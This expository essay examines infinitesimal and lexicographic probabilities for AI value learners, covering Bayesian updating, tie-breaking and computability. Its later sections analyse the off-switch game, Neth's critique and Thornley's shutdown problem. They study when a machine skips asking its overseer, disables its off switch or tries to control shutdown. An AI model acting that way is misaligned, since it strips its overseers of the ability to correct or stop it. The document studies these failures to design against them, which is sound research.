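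Treating small probabilities as powers of an infinitesimal can work well as an approximation. *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) tested such a scheme on a network for diagnosing car faults, in which the faults had an average prior of 0.00036. It compared the average probability that the scheme and ordinary probabilities gave to the true diagnosis. The results remained almost indistinguishable as the experimenters raised the average prior to 0.033, but the scheme did much worse at 0.089 and 0.214. Although these figures concern faults rather than slips and so don't transfer directly, they suggest caution about treating a 10% slip rate as infinitesimal.

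An infinitesimal slip rate also lets the machine recover from a false refutation. After three choices of B, the values 0.2 and 0.5 have a combined probability of about √ε, and later choices of the lottery can restore them. Skyrms proposed something similar in 1983. According to Wenmackers, he considered using orders of infinitesimals as a long-term memory, in which each update moves old information to a smaller order without destroying it. He found the idea simple in theory but impractical. Wenmackers thinks this judgment may have been too harsh, because the proposal amounts to using lexicographic probabilities. However, the usual rule for conditioning lexicographic probabilities destroys information, because it permanently discards a refuted level. A machine could recover without infinitesimals by keeping a record of the original prior and all her choices and recalculating when necessary.

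Refutation is more useful in game theory, because players usually see each other's moves without error. *Inertial Updating* (2023) explains that a move ruled out by an equilibrium has probability zero, so Bayes' theorem doesn't determine what the other players should believe after seeing it. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson addressed this by requiring these beliefs to be the limit of beliefs that gave every possibility a positive probability. Some theorists use infinitesimals directly, as in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025).

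*Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems* (2022) lists three main approaches to this problem in economics. One is the lexicographic system. Another, Roger Myerson's conditional probability system, specifies in advance what to believe after each event, much as a Popper function does. In the third, Pietro Ortoleva's hypothesis testing model, the agent can be seen as moving to the distribution closest to the prior among those that fit the evidence. All three need some listed possibility to fit the evidence, so they could help the value learner after "B, then the lottery" only if the designer had listed slips as possible.

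### Points and regions under a uniform prior

The equal-weight prior on a hyperfinite set of N values gives every θ between 0 and 1 an infinitesimal probability of 1/N. But regions of values have non-infinitesimal probabilities, so the machine can learn which region contains θ, just as it does with the ordinary uniform prior.

Suppose she picks B twice at q = 0.6. Values of θ above 0.6 have a likelihood of 0.81 and values below it have a likelihood of 0.01, so the probability of the data is infinitely close to 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.33. The interval from 0.79 to 0.81 had a prior probability of about 0.02. Its posterior probability is infinitely close to the ordinary posterior, 0.02 × 0.81/0.33, or about 0.049. The probability of θ = 0.8 rises from 1/N to about 2.45/N.

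More choices can make the interval almost certain. If she picks B over a lottery with q = 0.79 four times, and then picks a lottery with q = 0.81 over B four times, the interval's posterior probability is about 0.993. The probability of exactly 0.8 is still only about 50/N, because the interval contains about N/50 values and the eight choices were equally likely under each of them.

The agreement between the two posteriors depends on some conditions:

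- The infinitesimal prior must give each ordinary region a probability infinitely close to its ordinary one. Equal weights don't guarantee this without a suitable ultrafilter.
- The data must have a non-infinitesimal probability. Dividing by an infinitesimal can turn an infinitesimal disagreement into a large one, as with the exact tie for which different limits gave estimates of 1/2 and 2/3.
- The likelihood must be an ordinary bounded function of θ. Likelihoods are probabilities, so they never exceed 1, but a designer could break this condition by letting the slip rate be infinitesimal.

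Under the 90% model, the likelihood is a step function that changes only at the values of q in the lotteries offered, so the calculation requires only the probabilities of finitely many intervals and points. For other likelihoods, *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) gives a more general result. It defines an ordinary distribution, called the push-down, by taking the standard part of the probability of each ordinary set. The average of an ordinary function under the hyperreal distribution is infinitely close to its average under the push-down. A posterior is a ratio of two such averages, so the two posteriors are also infinitely close if the denominator isn't infinitesimal.

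However, the push-down may be only finitely additive. *Existence of matching priors on compact spaces* (2020) obtains ordinary distributions infinitesimally close to hyperreal ones when the parameter space is compact (for a set of real numbers, closed and bounded), as the interval from 0 to 1 is. The set of all whole numbers is not compact, and in the book lottery the push-down gives every finite range probability zero.

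A designer can also start from an ordinary prior and make it regular. *Hyperreal-Valued Probability Measures Approximating a Real-Valued Measure* (Hofweber and Schindler 2016) proves that every ordinary probability distribution has a regular hyperreal counterpart that differs from it by at most an infinitesimal. This applies to the joint distribution of utility functions and choices. If the data had an ordinary probability of 0.33, their new probability is within an infinitesimal of 0.33, and the probability that the data occur and a given hypothesis is true also changes by at most an infinitesimal. The ratio of the two, which is the hypothesis's posterior probability, can therefore change only by an infinitesimal. Making a prior regular in this way has no visible effect on what the machine learns from noisy choices, whether the original prior was good or gave the true utility function probability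 zero.

An infinitesimal prior probability is too small to help with the person who doesn't care whether her phone is blue or grey. Under the 90% model, her twenty evenly divided choices raise the probability of θ = 0 only from 1/N to about 27,000/N, so the machine's estimate of θ stays infinitely close to 0.5. The machine makes the same mistake as it did with the ordinary uniform prior, which a point mass of 0.01 was enough to correct.

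Statisticians also use priors with infinitesimal probabilities to prove theorems about ordinary statistics. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) places such priors on hyperfinite sets that contain every ordinary parameter value, to characterise the ordinary decision procedures that no other procedure beats by a fixed margin at every parameter value. This use does not require any single parameter value to become probable.

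### When the answer is known before the question

Mixing infinitesimal and ordinary priors causes a further problem for learning. Suppose the designer can't decide between two models of how many books the person wants, the fair lottery and the ordinary prior 1/(n(n + 1)), and gives each a probability of one half. The person then says she wants exactly 12. That answer had a probability of 1/α under the fair lottery and 1/156 under the ordinary prior, so the fair lottery's probability falls to about 156/α. Any other whole number would also have made it infinitesimal. The machine can therefore predict before asking that her answer will make it abandon the fair lottery, yet it starts out giving that model a probability of one half.

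Mathematicians call such probabilities nonconglomerable, because the prior lies outside the range of the posteriors that the possible answers would produce. Pruss used an example of this kind, due to Lester Dubins, to argue that hyperreal probabilities let people reason to a foregone conclusion. *Repelling a Prussian charge with a solution to a paradox of Dubins* replies that his argument relies on conditionalisation, the rule that new probabilities should equal the old ones conditional on the evidence, and disputes its use in these cases. A value learner that updates by Bayes' theorem can't use this reply without a replacement for the theorem. The designer would do better to leave the fair lottery out of the mixture, since any exact answer eliminates it.

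### Infinitely long evidence

A defender of infinitesimals could point out that 9ⁿε need not be infinitesimal if n is infinite. *Transfinite Modal Logic* (2022) considers a case in which one possibility gains infinitely many pieces of evidence while each alternative gains only one. In the same way, the machine estimating θ would condition on an infinite number M of choices of B, which would make the odds on 0.8 about 9ᴹε.

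Whether this is enough depends on the size of ε. If ε is 1/M, the odds become infinite and the machine is almost certain of 0.8. If ε is 1/81ᴹ, the odds are 1/9ᴹ, which is still infinitesimal. The designer would therefore have to justify the size of ε, even though it made no difference to choices between ordinary utilities. In any case, the machine will have observed only finitely many choices at any point, even in an endless sequence, so its odds on 0.8 will still be infinitesimal. For example, a machine that observed one choice every second for a billion years would have about 3 × 10¹⁶ choices to condition on.

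Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, argues that learning may require more than positive probabilities. He asks when a Bayesian's probabilities are certain to converge as evidence accumulates, rather than converging only with probability 1. He concludes that the prior probabilities of the propositions learned must all stay above some positive real number. From this he derives a requirement called strong regularity, which infinitesimal probabilities can't satisfy. Strong regularity also excludes infinite lists of hypotheses, and Nielsen expects many people to find it unacceptable.

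The requirement seems too strong for a value learner, which can do well with an infinite list of hypotheses whose priors shrink towards zero. But a real lower bound is useful for any hypothesis that the designer wants the machine to be able to learn. For 0.8 to reach even odds within 100 choices that each favour it by nine to one, its prior must be at least about one in 2.7 × 10⁹⁵. A computer can store that number, but any infinitesimal prior would be too small.

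### Marking what is possible

Another defence is that infinitesimals represent possibility, whether or not they help with learning. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) calls it illogical to give probability zero to both a possibility and an impossibility. It assigns one unit of evidence to each member of an infinite set, so each has an infinitesimal share of the total. It concedes that zeros are not usually a practical problem, since people typically compare infinite sets whose ratio is finite.

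This aim is coherent, and the learning result doesn't count against it. But Easwaran replies that a probability model already includes a set of possibilities as well as their probabilities. A machine can include θ = 0.8 in that set with probability zero and leave out θ = 1.3, which distinguishes the two without an infinitesimal.

A machine with finite data cannot rely on infinitely long evidence. Assigning infinitesimal probabilities to possibilities helps it condition on an exact report, such as a person's report of a tie between two options, if it has good reason to trust the report. If it has only the person's fallible choices, they can make a hypothesis probable only if the hypothesis has a positive real prior probability or belongs to a region that does.

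## Acting on infinitesimal doubt

After updating, the machine still has to choose something for the person. The usual rule is to pick the option x with the highest expected utility, averaged over the candidate utility functions u:

EU(x) = [sum over all candidates u of P(u | D) × u(x)]

The estimate of θ that decided whether she got B or the lottery was an average of this kind.

### A common scale for the candidates

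The average makes sense only if the candidates share a scale. Multiplying one candidate by ten changes the average but none of the choices that candidate predicts. Suppose θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8 each have probability 1/2. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0 under both, B is worth 0.5 on average, and the machine gives her the lottery with q = 0.6. If the designer had instead written the second candidate with A worth 10, B worth 8 and C worth 0, the averages would be 4.1 for B and 3.3 for the lottery, and the machine would give her B.

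The designer can't tell from her choices which version is right, so the designer has to choose the scale. One option is to set A to 1 and C to 0. Another is the scale used for the circle of preferences, where the squares of the utilities add up to 1.5. On that scale, the gap between the best and worst outcomes is 1.5 when θ = 0 and about 1.73 when θ = 0.5, so the second candidate counts for about 15% more than it does when A is 1 and C is 0.

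### Breaking ties

Suppose all utilities lie between −100 and 100, and a group of candidate utility functions has an infinitesimal total probability ε. Two options can differ by at most 200 under any candidate, so the group can shift the difference in expected utility by at most 200ε. If the other candidates favour one option by even a millionth, the group can't reverse the decision. It matters only when the rest of the prior leaves the two options tied or infinitesimally close. Observing the person's choices won't change this if the person sometimes makes mistakes, because the group's probability will still be infinitesimal after updating.

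Exact ties between B and a lottery are rare, but ties are common when most candidates assign the same utility to the available options. Suppose the machine is clearing her desk and finds an old concert ticket. Under every candidate with an ordinary probability, she doesn't care what happens to it. Under one candidate with probability ε, keeping the ticket is worth 5 to her. Keeping it has an expected gain of 5ε, so the machine puts it in a drawer. If that candidate had probability zero, the machine would be indifferent and might throw the ticket away.

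In this example, keeping the ticket weakly dominates discarding it, as refusing the bet did in Shimony's argument. *When No Price Is Right* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes weak dominance from strict dominance, where one option is better in every case, and uniform dominance, where it is better by at least some fixed positive amount. If x weakly dominates y, an agent with a regular prior always prefers x, because the difference in expected utility is a sum of terms P(u) × (u(x) − u(y)), none of which is negative and at least one of which is positive. An ordinary prior may give probability zero to every candidate with u(x) > u(y), which makes the sum zero.

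Some ordinary priors even fail to rank a strictly dominant option higher. In the book lottery, suppose one option is better than another by 1/n if she wants n books. A real-valued prior that treats all whole numbers alike gives the better option an expected gain of zero, because the gain is smaller than any given positive number for all but finitely many n, and those finitely many n have total probability zero. The infinitesimal version gives a tiny but positive expected gain of about (ln α)/α.

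This is the best case for infinitesimals in decisions. The designer can be almost certain that she doesn't care about the ticket, and the machine will still save it when doing so has no downside. However, a prior of one in a trillion would also save the ticket, as would a zero prior combined with a rule against weakly dominated acts. Unlike that rule, an infinitesimal prior can also settle choices where neither option dominates. If a drawer is better under a candidate with probability ε and an album is better under one with probability ε², the machine chooses the drawer. The designer then needs a reason for treating the first candidate as more probable than the second.

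The precaution also has to be free. If the space in the drawer is worth 0.001 to her, the machine throws the ticket away.

A prior that follows Cromwell's rule completely also leaves few options dominated. Such a prior includes every utility function, including one under which she would be glad to lose the ticket. Keeping the ticket is worse under that function, so keeping it no longer dominates, and the machine has to weigh one infinitesimal against another. An option can be best whatever she wants only if its advantage doesn't depend on her preferences. Letting her decide is such an option, provided that she never makes mistakes and asking her has no downside.

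### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses this choice as a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot doesn't. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

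A rational person lets the robot go ahead unless U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never worse than acting or switching off, whatever her utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly better if the robot gives positive probability both to U being positive and to U being negative. The result depends on her decision carrying information about U. If the robot were instead switched off at random, independently of U, waiting would yield a weighted average of the expected values of acting and switching off, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

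The condition requires only positive probabilities, and by the dominance argument an infinitesimal one is enough. But the incentive to wait may then be infinitesimal too, as an example shows. Let the action be worth 1 if the machine is right about what she wants and −10 if it is wrong, and let p be the probability that it is wrong. Acting at once has an expected utility of (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. Asking a person who never errs is worth 1 − p, because she stops the action whenever it is wrong. Asking therefore gains 10p. (If p is above 1/11, acting is worse than switching off, so the machine should compare asking with switching off instead.)

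If asking takes up time worth 0.01 to her, it is worthwhile only if 10p is more than 0.01. So p must exceed 0.001, which no infinitesimal does.

Now suppose that asking is free but she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Asking is worth 0.95(1 − p) − 0.05 × 10p, or 0.95 − 1.45p. This is better than acting only if p is above 0.05/9.55, or about 0.5%.

| Probability of being wrong | Act at once | Ask, she never errs, free | Ask, she never errs, cost 0.01 | Ask, she errs 5% of the time, free |
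|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| ε | 1 − 11ε | 1 − ε | 0.99 − ε | 0.95 − 1.45ε |
| 0.0005 | 0.9945 | 0.9995 | 0.9895 | 0.9493 |
| 0.002 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.947 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.936 |

The 0.5% threshold is mostly due to her stopping good actions by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an error model in which she lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is such that she wrongly stops the good action 5% of the time, she approves the bad one less than once in a trillion times. Yet the threshold only falls from 0.52% to 0.50%. Their example of someone a machine shouldn't consult is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a driverless car. The car already has the correct goal, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is following it.

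Higher stakes lower the threshold for asking but don't remove it. If a wrong action loses L units of utility and asking an infallible person loses c, the machine does better to ask when the probability p that the action is wrong is above c/L. With L at ten million and c at 0.01, that threshold is one in a billion. A designer who wants the machine to ask in such a case therefore knows roughly how much doubt it must still have at the time, and that amount is an ordinary real number, not an infinitesimal.

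Infinitesimal doubt could be enough to justify asking if the person's error rate were infinitesimal too. In the example with losses of 10, if asking loses nothing, it is worthwhile when p is more than about a tenth of her error rate. If her error rate were √ε, as in one of the models for updating, a doubt of ε would still be too small.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, so two priors that give the same values for those statistics lead to the same decision, no matter how much their probabilities for individual utility functions differ.

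### When the machine learns from her choices

The original game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. Benavoli and colleagues add the learning step. In their version, the person first sends a message consisting of choices she has made. The machine computes a posterior from them, starting with a Gaussian-process prior, and then decides whether to replace the status quo with a new act, do nothing, or defer to her. They find four cases when messages are free:

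- If she never errs and the machine is certain of her utilities, deferring is as good as the best alternative.
- If she sometimes errs and the machine is certain, deferring is never optimal.
- If she never errs and the machine is uncertain, deferring is always optimal.
- If she sometimes errs and the machine is uncertain, the answer depends on the posterior and on how often she errs.

They conclude that a machine must represent its uncertainty to remain under a fallible person's supervision. They also show that when messages carry a penalty, a machine that is certain never defers, even to someone who never errs. They advise a person who values her role as supervisor not to penalise the machine for asking.

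Their cases don't include infinitesimal doubt, but the thresholds above show where it would fit among them. The table assumes that costs and error rates are ordinary positive numbers and that the machine's main candidates favour one option by an ordinary amount.

| Person and cost of asking | Machine is certain | Machine has infinitesimal doubt | Machine has ordinary doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs, free | Indifferent between asking and the best alternative | Asks | Asks |
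| Never errs, some cost | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | Asks if the doubt is large enough |
| Sometimes errs, free | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | Asks if the doubt is large enough |

The first row is the only case in which an infinitesimal doubt makes the machine behave differently from one that is certain, and no real person fits that case.

Benavoli and colleagues tested their conclusion in 1,000 simulated runs. In each run, they drew a utility function from a Gaussian process, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and let the machine choose between acting, doing nothing and deferring. They compared four ways of computing the machine's beliefs. One kept only the most probable utility function, much as an ordinary neural network would, and the machine never deferred when it used this method. The other three represented uncertainty with varying accuracy, and the machine deferred in some runs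 with each of them. It made similar decisions with all three, which suggests that a rough approximation to the posterior is far better than none.

The simulation draws people's utility functions from the kind of prior that the machine assumes, so it doesn't test a badly chosen prior. It does show that deference doesn't require regularity. A Gaussian process gives probability zero to every individual utility function but ordinary positive probability to the new act being worse than the status quo, and the machine's decision to defer depends on this second probability.

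### Neth's criticism and the replies

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference, because a machine may not value learning and may not trust what it learns. The case for deference resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem, which implies that free information never lowers the expected utility of a later decision. Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditioning. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, since evidence can mislead. Exact conditioning is also computationally intractable, so a realistic machine should allow that it might update wrongly. Neth argues that any positive probability of this makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

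Neth adds in a footnote that the theorem can also fail if probabilities are only finitely additive, as the standard parts of an infinitesimal prior may be. Suppose the machine's prior is an even mixture of the fair lottery, which describes collectors, and the prior 1/(n(n + 1)), which describes casual readers. A large bookcase is worth 3 to a collector and −1 to a casual reader, so the machine expects a gain of 1 from buying it without asking anything. If it first asks how many books she wants, any exact answer will all but eliminate the fair lottery, so it will take her for a casual reader and won't buy the bookcase. It can foresee this, so it expects a gain of 0 if it asks. It would therefore turn down a free answer, and would even pay to avoid hearing one, although the prior was meant to keep it open to evidence.

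Neth's other argument applies even if every assumption of Good's theorem holds. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and his probability distribution for its utility to her is uniform between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. Deferring to her has an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking at once. At 2%, the expected utility of deferring falls to about 39.7. Rob still has no objection to learning her answer if he can ignore it and book anyway, but deferring removes that option.

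Even if a person is very reliable, a sufficiently confident machine will act without asking them as long as their error rate is above zero. A machine with only infinitesimal doubt is confident enough at every ordinary error rate. Neth's deeper complaint is that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. If deference depends on the prior, the designer has to get the prior right, which may be just as hard.

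Benavoli and colleagues reply to several of these points. They agree that human preferences can be too incomplete for a single utility function, but say that a machine can learn such preferences with ordinary Bayesian methods. They answer the complaint about computation with their simulation, in which approximate updating did well. They find that a person has no incentive to lie to the machine, because it maximises her utility, but they leave games with several people for later work. They accept that it is an open question how a machine should keep updating over time.

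They correctly point out that their model allows for human error from the start, but this doesn't remove Neth's objection about misleading answers. By their own result, when the person errs and the machine is uncertain, whether the machine defers depends on its posterior, and so on its prior. The proof about lying also doesn't cover a garbled message or a person who deceives herself. The two papers are consistent, because one shows that uncertainty is necessary for deference to a fallible person and the other shows that it isn't sufficient.

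In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber et al. (2025) study a version of the game in which the person and the machine know different things. More communication never lowers their shared payoff, but a limited amount can make the machine defer less.

### Utilities with more than one level

So far the utilities have been ordinary numbers, and only the probabilities could be infinitesimal. A designer can also make some outcomes infinitely more important than others, whether or not the prior contains infinitesimal probabilities.

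Benavoli and colleagues propose it for a problem that Thornley describes in *The shutdown problem* (2024). The aim is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to control whether the button is pressed, even to their own detriment.

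In the proposal, each of the machine's options has two parts, whether it shuts down and what it does about its task. If the person's preferences about one part don't depend on the other, her utility is the sum of a term for shutdown and a term for the task. Benavoli and colleagues show that the shutdown term must then depend on her instruction, with a bonus γ for doing as she said. Any finite bonus fails if there are enough tasks. If each task is worth up to 10 and γ = 25, the machine will give up two tasks to shut down when told to, but it will carry on if there are three tasks worth 30 in total. An infinite bonus, in the usual sense of ∞, also fails. Since ∞ + 8 and ∞ + 5 both equal ∞, a machine that obeys can't distinguish a good result from a poor one.

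A lexicographic utility avoids both problems by keeping the two terms separate, as a pair. The machine compares the first numbers, and compares the second numbers only if the first are equal. Obeying with no task done, (1, 0), therefore beats disobeying with three tasks done, (0, 30). Between two ways of obeying, (1, 8) beats (1, 5). A hyperreal bonus of 1/ε would have the same effect, because 1/ε + 8 is greater than 1/ε + 5 and both are greater than any ordinary number.

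Utilities of this kind violate the continuity axiom of standard expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose an agent ranks obeying with eight units of work above obeying with five, and both above disobeying. A gamble between the best and the worst is then worse than obeying with five units if it carries any non-infinitesimal risk of disobeying, however small, and better if it carries no risk. As Schervish and colleagues put it, some things have no fair price. A comment on the forum post *Evaluating the Infinite* suggests that expected utility theory could still work with hyperreal values for outcomes if theorists dropped the axiom or let it use infinitesimal probabilities. With such probabilities, a gamble with a 3ε risk of losing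 the bonus of 1/ε would be about as good as obeying with five units of work.

Benavoli and colleagues advise designers to build in the first level and let the machine learn only the second. If the machine had to learn both from data that didn't record what instruction the person had given, it would learn whichever answer was more common. Building in the first level is an exception to Cromwell's rule, because the machine assigns probability 1 to the claim that when the person tells it to shut down, she wants that more than any number of completed tasks. A designer may have good reason to do this, because a machine that could learn the opposite might refuse to shut down.

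They are more cautious about giving other rules the same priority. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a machine whose top priority is "do not kill" might refuse to fetch coffee by car. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

### An infinitesimal chance of an infinite loss

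An infinitesimal probability may not be negligible if the stakes can be infinite. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Torture and Dust Specks and Joy* notes that multiplying the two might give an ordinary finite number, which the machine could trade off in the usual way. Whether the product is finite depends on the sizes of the probability and the stakes.

We return to the off-switch example, now with p = ε and a loss of L instead of 10. An infallible person is available at a cost of 0.01.

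| Loss if the machine is wrong | Expected loss, ε × L | If the machine can ask | If it can't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10ε | Acts | Acts |
| 1/√ε | √ε | Acts | Acts |
| 1/(1,000ε) | 0.001 | Acts | Acts |
| 1/(10ε) | 0.1 | Asks | Acts |
| 1/ε² | 1/ε | Asks | Switches itself off |

The loss is infinite in every row below the first, but the expected loss can be infinitesimal, finite or infinite. The third and fourth rows differ only by a factor of 100, which is enough to change whether the machine asks. In the last row, asking is safe only because the person never errs. If she approved a wrong action 5% of the time, asking would have an expected loss of 0.05/ε, and the machine would switch itself off.

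The designer therefore has to justify both sizes, and no evidence about the person can settle them. The person's choices can't show that a loss is 1/(10ε) rather than 1/(1,000ε) unless she faces gambles with infinitesimal probabilities, and nobody can offer her those. A lexicographic pair has the same problem, because it ranks the first number above the second but doesn't determine what an ε chance of losing a unit of the first is worth in units of the second.

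### Whether the top level decides everything

With ordinary probabilities and infinite stakes, lower levels may never matter. Commenters on *Torture and Dust Specks and Joy* object that any real uncertainty reduces a theory with several levels to one with a single level. Almost every action changes the probability of the gravest outcomes at least slightly, and even a slight change outweighs everything at lower levels. One commenter argues that if we cared infinitely more about not dying in a crash than about reaching our destination, we would never drive. Even if two options seemed equally risky, it would be better to investigate further than to decide based on lower-level considerations.

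Louis_Brown, the post's author, replies with a choice between granola and cereal. The destruction of the universe matters far more than crunchiness, but any effect of breakfast on it is too small to detect, and the time it would take to look for one is better spent on other decisions. So people can compare options at the highest level where they know of a difference. A critic answers that the granola company might belong to a conglomerate with oil interests, in which case the choice of breakfast affects the climate. Louis_Brown agrees that somebody who knows such a fact should choose on that basis, and doesn't mind if the theory collapses in practice, because it was meant to answer a theoretical question.

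The reply works for a person who can't detect small differences, but it is weaker for a machine that calculates with explicit probabilities. Two estimates computed to many decimal places will seldom be exactly equal, so the machine will usually have the kind of knowledge that Louis_Brown says should decide the matter.

In its simplest form, the shutdown proposal avoids the objection because all obedient options tie exactly on the first number, which depends only on whether the machine's chosen option matches the instruction. The task then decides between them. But the objection applies again if obedience can fail by accident. Suppose one plan gets nothing done and carries a one-in-a-trillion risk that the machine will miss a shutdown instruction, while another completes a month's work and carries a two-in-a-trillion risk. A machine that maximises the probability of obeying before it considers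 the task will choose the plan that gets nothing done.

With a finite bonus of a million for obeying, the additional risk would reduce expected utility by only 0.000001, and the machine would do the work. But if each task is worth 10, more than 100,000 tasks would outweigh an instruction to shut down. A designer who can limit the number of tasks can choose a finite bonus large enough to outweigh them all, and the machine can still accept a negligible risk to be useful.

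## What the calculations cost

A machine with three candidates for θ can update its prior with a few multiplications, but the work grows quickly with the number of outcomes. With ten outcomes, and the best and worst set to 1 and 0, a utility function has eight free numbers. If the machine considers 100 values for each, it has 10¹⁶ candidates, and the denominator of Bayes' theorem is a sum over all of them, so ordinary value learners use approximations. Infinitesimals add more computation, from a small amount to a prohibitive one, depending on how much of the hyperreal number system the designer wants to keep.

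### What ordinary value learners approximate

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine uses an expert's actions to infer a reward function, which scores each step of a task. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) states that the posterior over reward functions has no exact formula except in a few special cases. One way to approximate it is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk among candidate reward functions that, in the long run, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. This method can sample from the true posterior, but it works poorly when there are many unknowns, and the original version also had to solve a planning problem many times.

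Variational inference is faster. It adjusts the parameters of a simple family of distributions, such as the normal ones, to fit the posterior, but the result can misstate the uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues criticise an earlier variational method for greatly understating the spread of plausible rewards, and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same method's uncertainty estimates unreliable for deciding what to ask the expert next. Bajgar and colleagues' own method models the uncertainty about the long-run value of each action, and they present it as the first Bayesian method to learn from raw pixels.

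Reward models for language models are larger still. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant approach. Developers train several models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. An alternative, the Laplace approximation, finds the best-fitting parameters and places a normal distribution around them. The distribution's width comes from the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with seven billion parameters, that table would have about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ distinct entries, so developers usually apply the method to a small part of the model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it only to the last layer, which has about 512 parameters, so the table has about 131,000 distinct entries.

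### Why a program can't use all the hyperreals

The hyperreals depend on an ultrafilter, and no program can decide which sets of positions are large under an ultrafilter. Suppose we pick a set of positions by flipping a fair coin for each one. Changing finitely many flips never affects whether the set is large, so the probability that it is large can only be 0 or 1. But swapping heads and tails turns the set into its complement, and exactly one of the two is large, so the probability would also have to be 1/2. The event "the set is large" therefore has no probability. If a program could test for it, the event would have one, because ordinary probability theory gives a probability to every event that we can define from single flips by countably many steps of "and", "or" and "not", and that includes any test a program could carry out.

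In 2004, Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah defined a particular hyperreal field without first choosing an ultrafilter, but their definition doesn't provide an algorithm.

No algorithm can correctly compare every pair of hyperreals, even when the choice of ultrafilter makes no difference to the answer. Let the nth term of a sequence be 1 if a certain computer program has halted within n steps, and 0 otherwise. Under every ultrafilter, the sequence represents 1 if the program ever halts and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm that could compare any such hyperreal with 0 would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

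Comparing real numbers exactly meets a similar obstacle, but a program can at least approximate them. Ten decimal places confine a real number to a tiny interval. The first ten billion terms of a sequence don't narrow down which hyperreal it represents, because changing finitely many terms leaves the hyperreal unchanged. Even Solomonoff's universal mixture is easier to approximate, because the approximations Wyeth and Hutter describe rise towards each exact value from below.

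A designer cannot avoid these problems by keeping only countably many hyperreals and labelling them 0, 1, 2 and so on. The whole numbers among them form a nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic, the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Such a model satisfies the axioms but also contains infinite numbers, such as the N used to build a prior on every θ. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no program can compute either addition or multiplication on the labels of a countable nonstandard model.

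The proof uses two groups of computer programs, those that halt and print 0 and those that halt and print 1. No algorithm can sort all programs into two classes that keep these groups apart. A nonstandard model contains a number c that the nth prime divides exactly when the nth program prints 0 within K steps, for some infinite K. If the model's addition were computable, an algorithm could test whether the nth prime p divides c by searching for a number d and a remainder r below p such that p copies of d, plus r, add up to c. This test would separate the two groups, so the model's addition can't be computable.

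The theorem applies to any countable part of the hyperreals that includes an infinite whole number and keeps the transfer principle for statements about whole numbers. A program can still compute with infinitesimals. For example, it can add, multiply, divide and compare ratios of polynomials in ε with rational coefficients. The sign of such a polynomial is the sign of its lowest-order nonzero term, so 3ε − 1,000ε² is positive. These operations are enough to apply Bayes' theorem to a finite list of candidates. Some computable number systems with infinitesimals even obey every first-order law of the real numbers that mentions only addition, multiplication and order. But the designer has to give up the hyperfinite set of N values, along with questions such as whether N is even.

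Benci, Cococcioni and Fiaschi (2022) accept this limit in *Non-Standard Analysis Revisited*. They treat the infinite number α as a symbol, and their basic axioms don't determine whether α is even or odd, or what sin(α) is. They consider most such questions irrelevant to applications. A designer can add an axiom that makes α a multiple of every whole number, which would make the probability of an even number in the book lottery exactly 1/2.

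### Arithmetic with a few levels

A member of the Levi-Civita field is a sum such as 2 + 3√ε − ε². It may have infinitely many terms, but only finitely many can have exponents below any given number. To compare two members, a program looks for the first term where they differ. Since it can't store infinitely many terms, it keeps those up to a chosen exponent.

In *The Algorithmic Numbers in Non-Archimedean Numerical Computing Environments*, Benci and Cococcioni (2021) designed formats for this purpose, some modelled on the floating-point standard that computers use for real numbers. An algorithmic number is a finite sum of powers of ε with real coefficients. The "bounded" format allows only whole-number powers and stores the leading power separately, so that 3ε⁵ + 2ε⁶ becomes ε⁵ × (3 + 2ε). Division can produce infinitely many terms, as in 1/(1 + ε) = 1 − ε + ε² − ε³ + …, so truncation is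 necessary. A fixed length also keeps every operation equally fast, while exact symbolic expressions tend to grow as a calculation proceeds.

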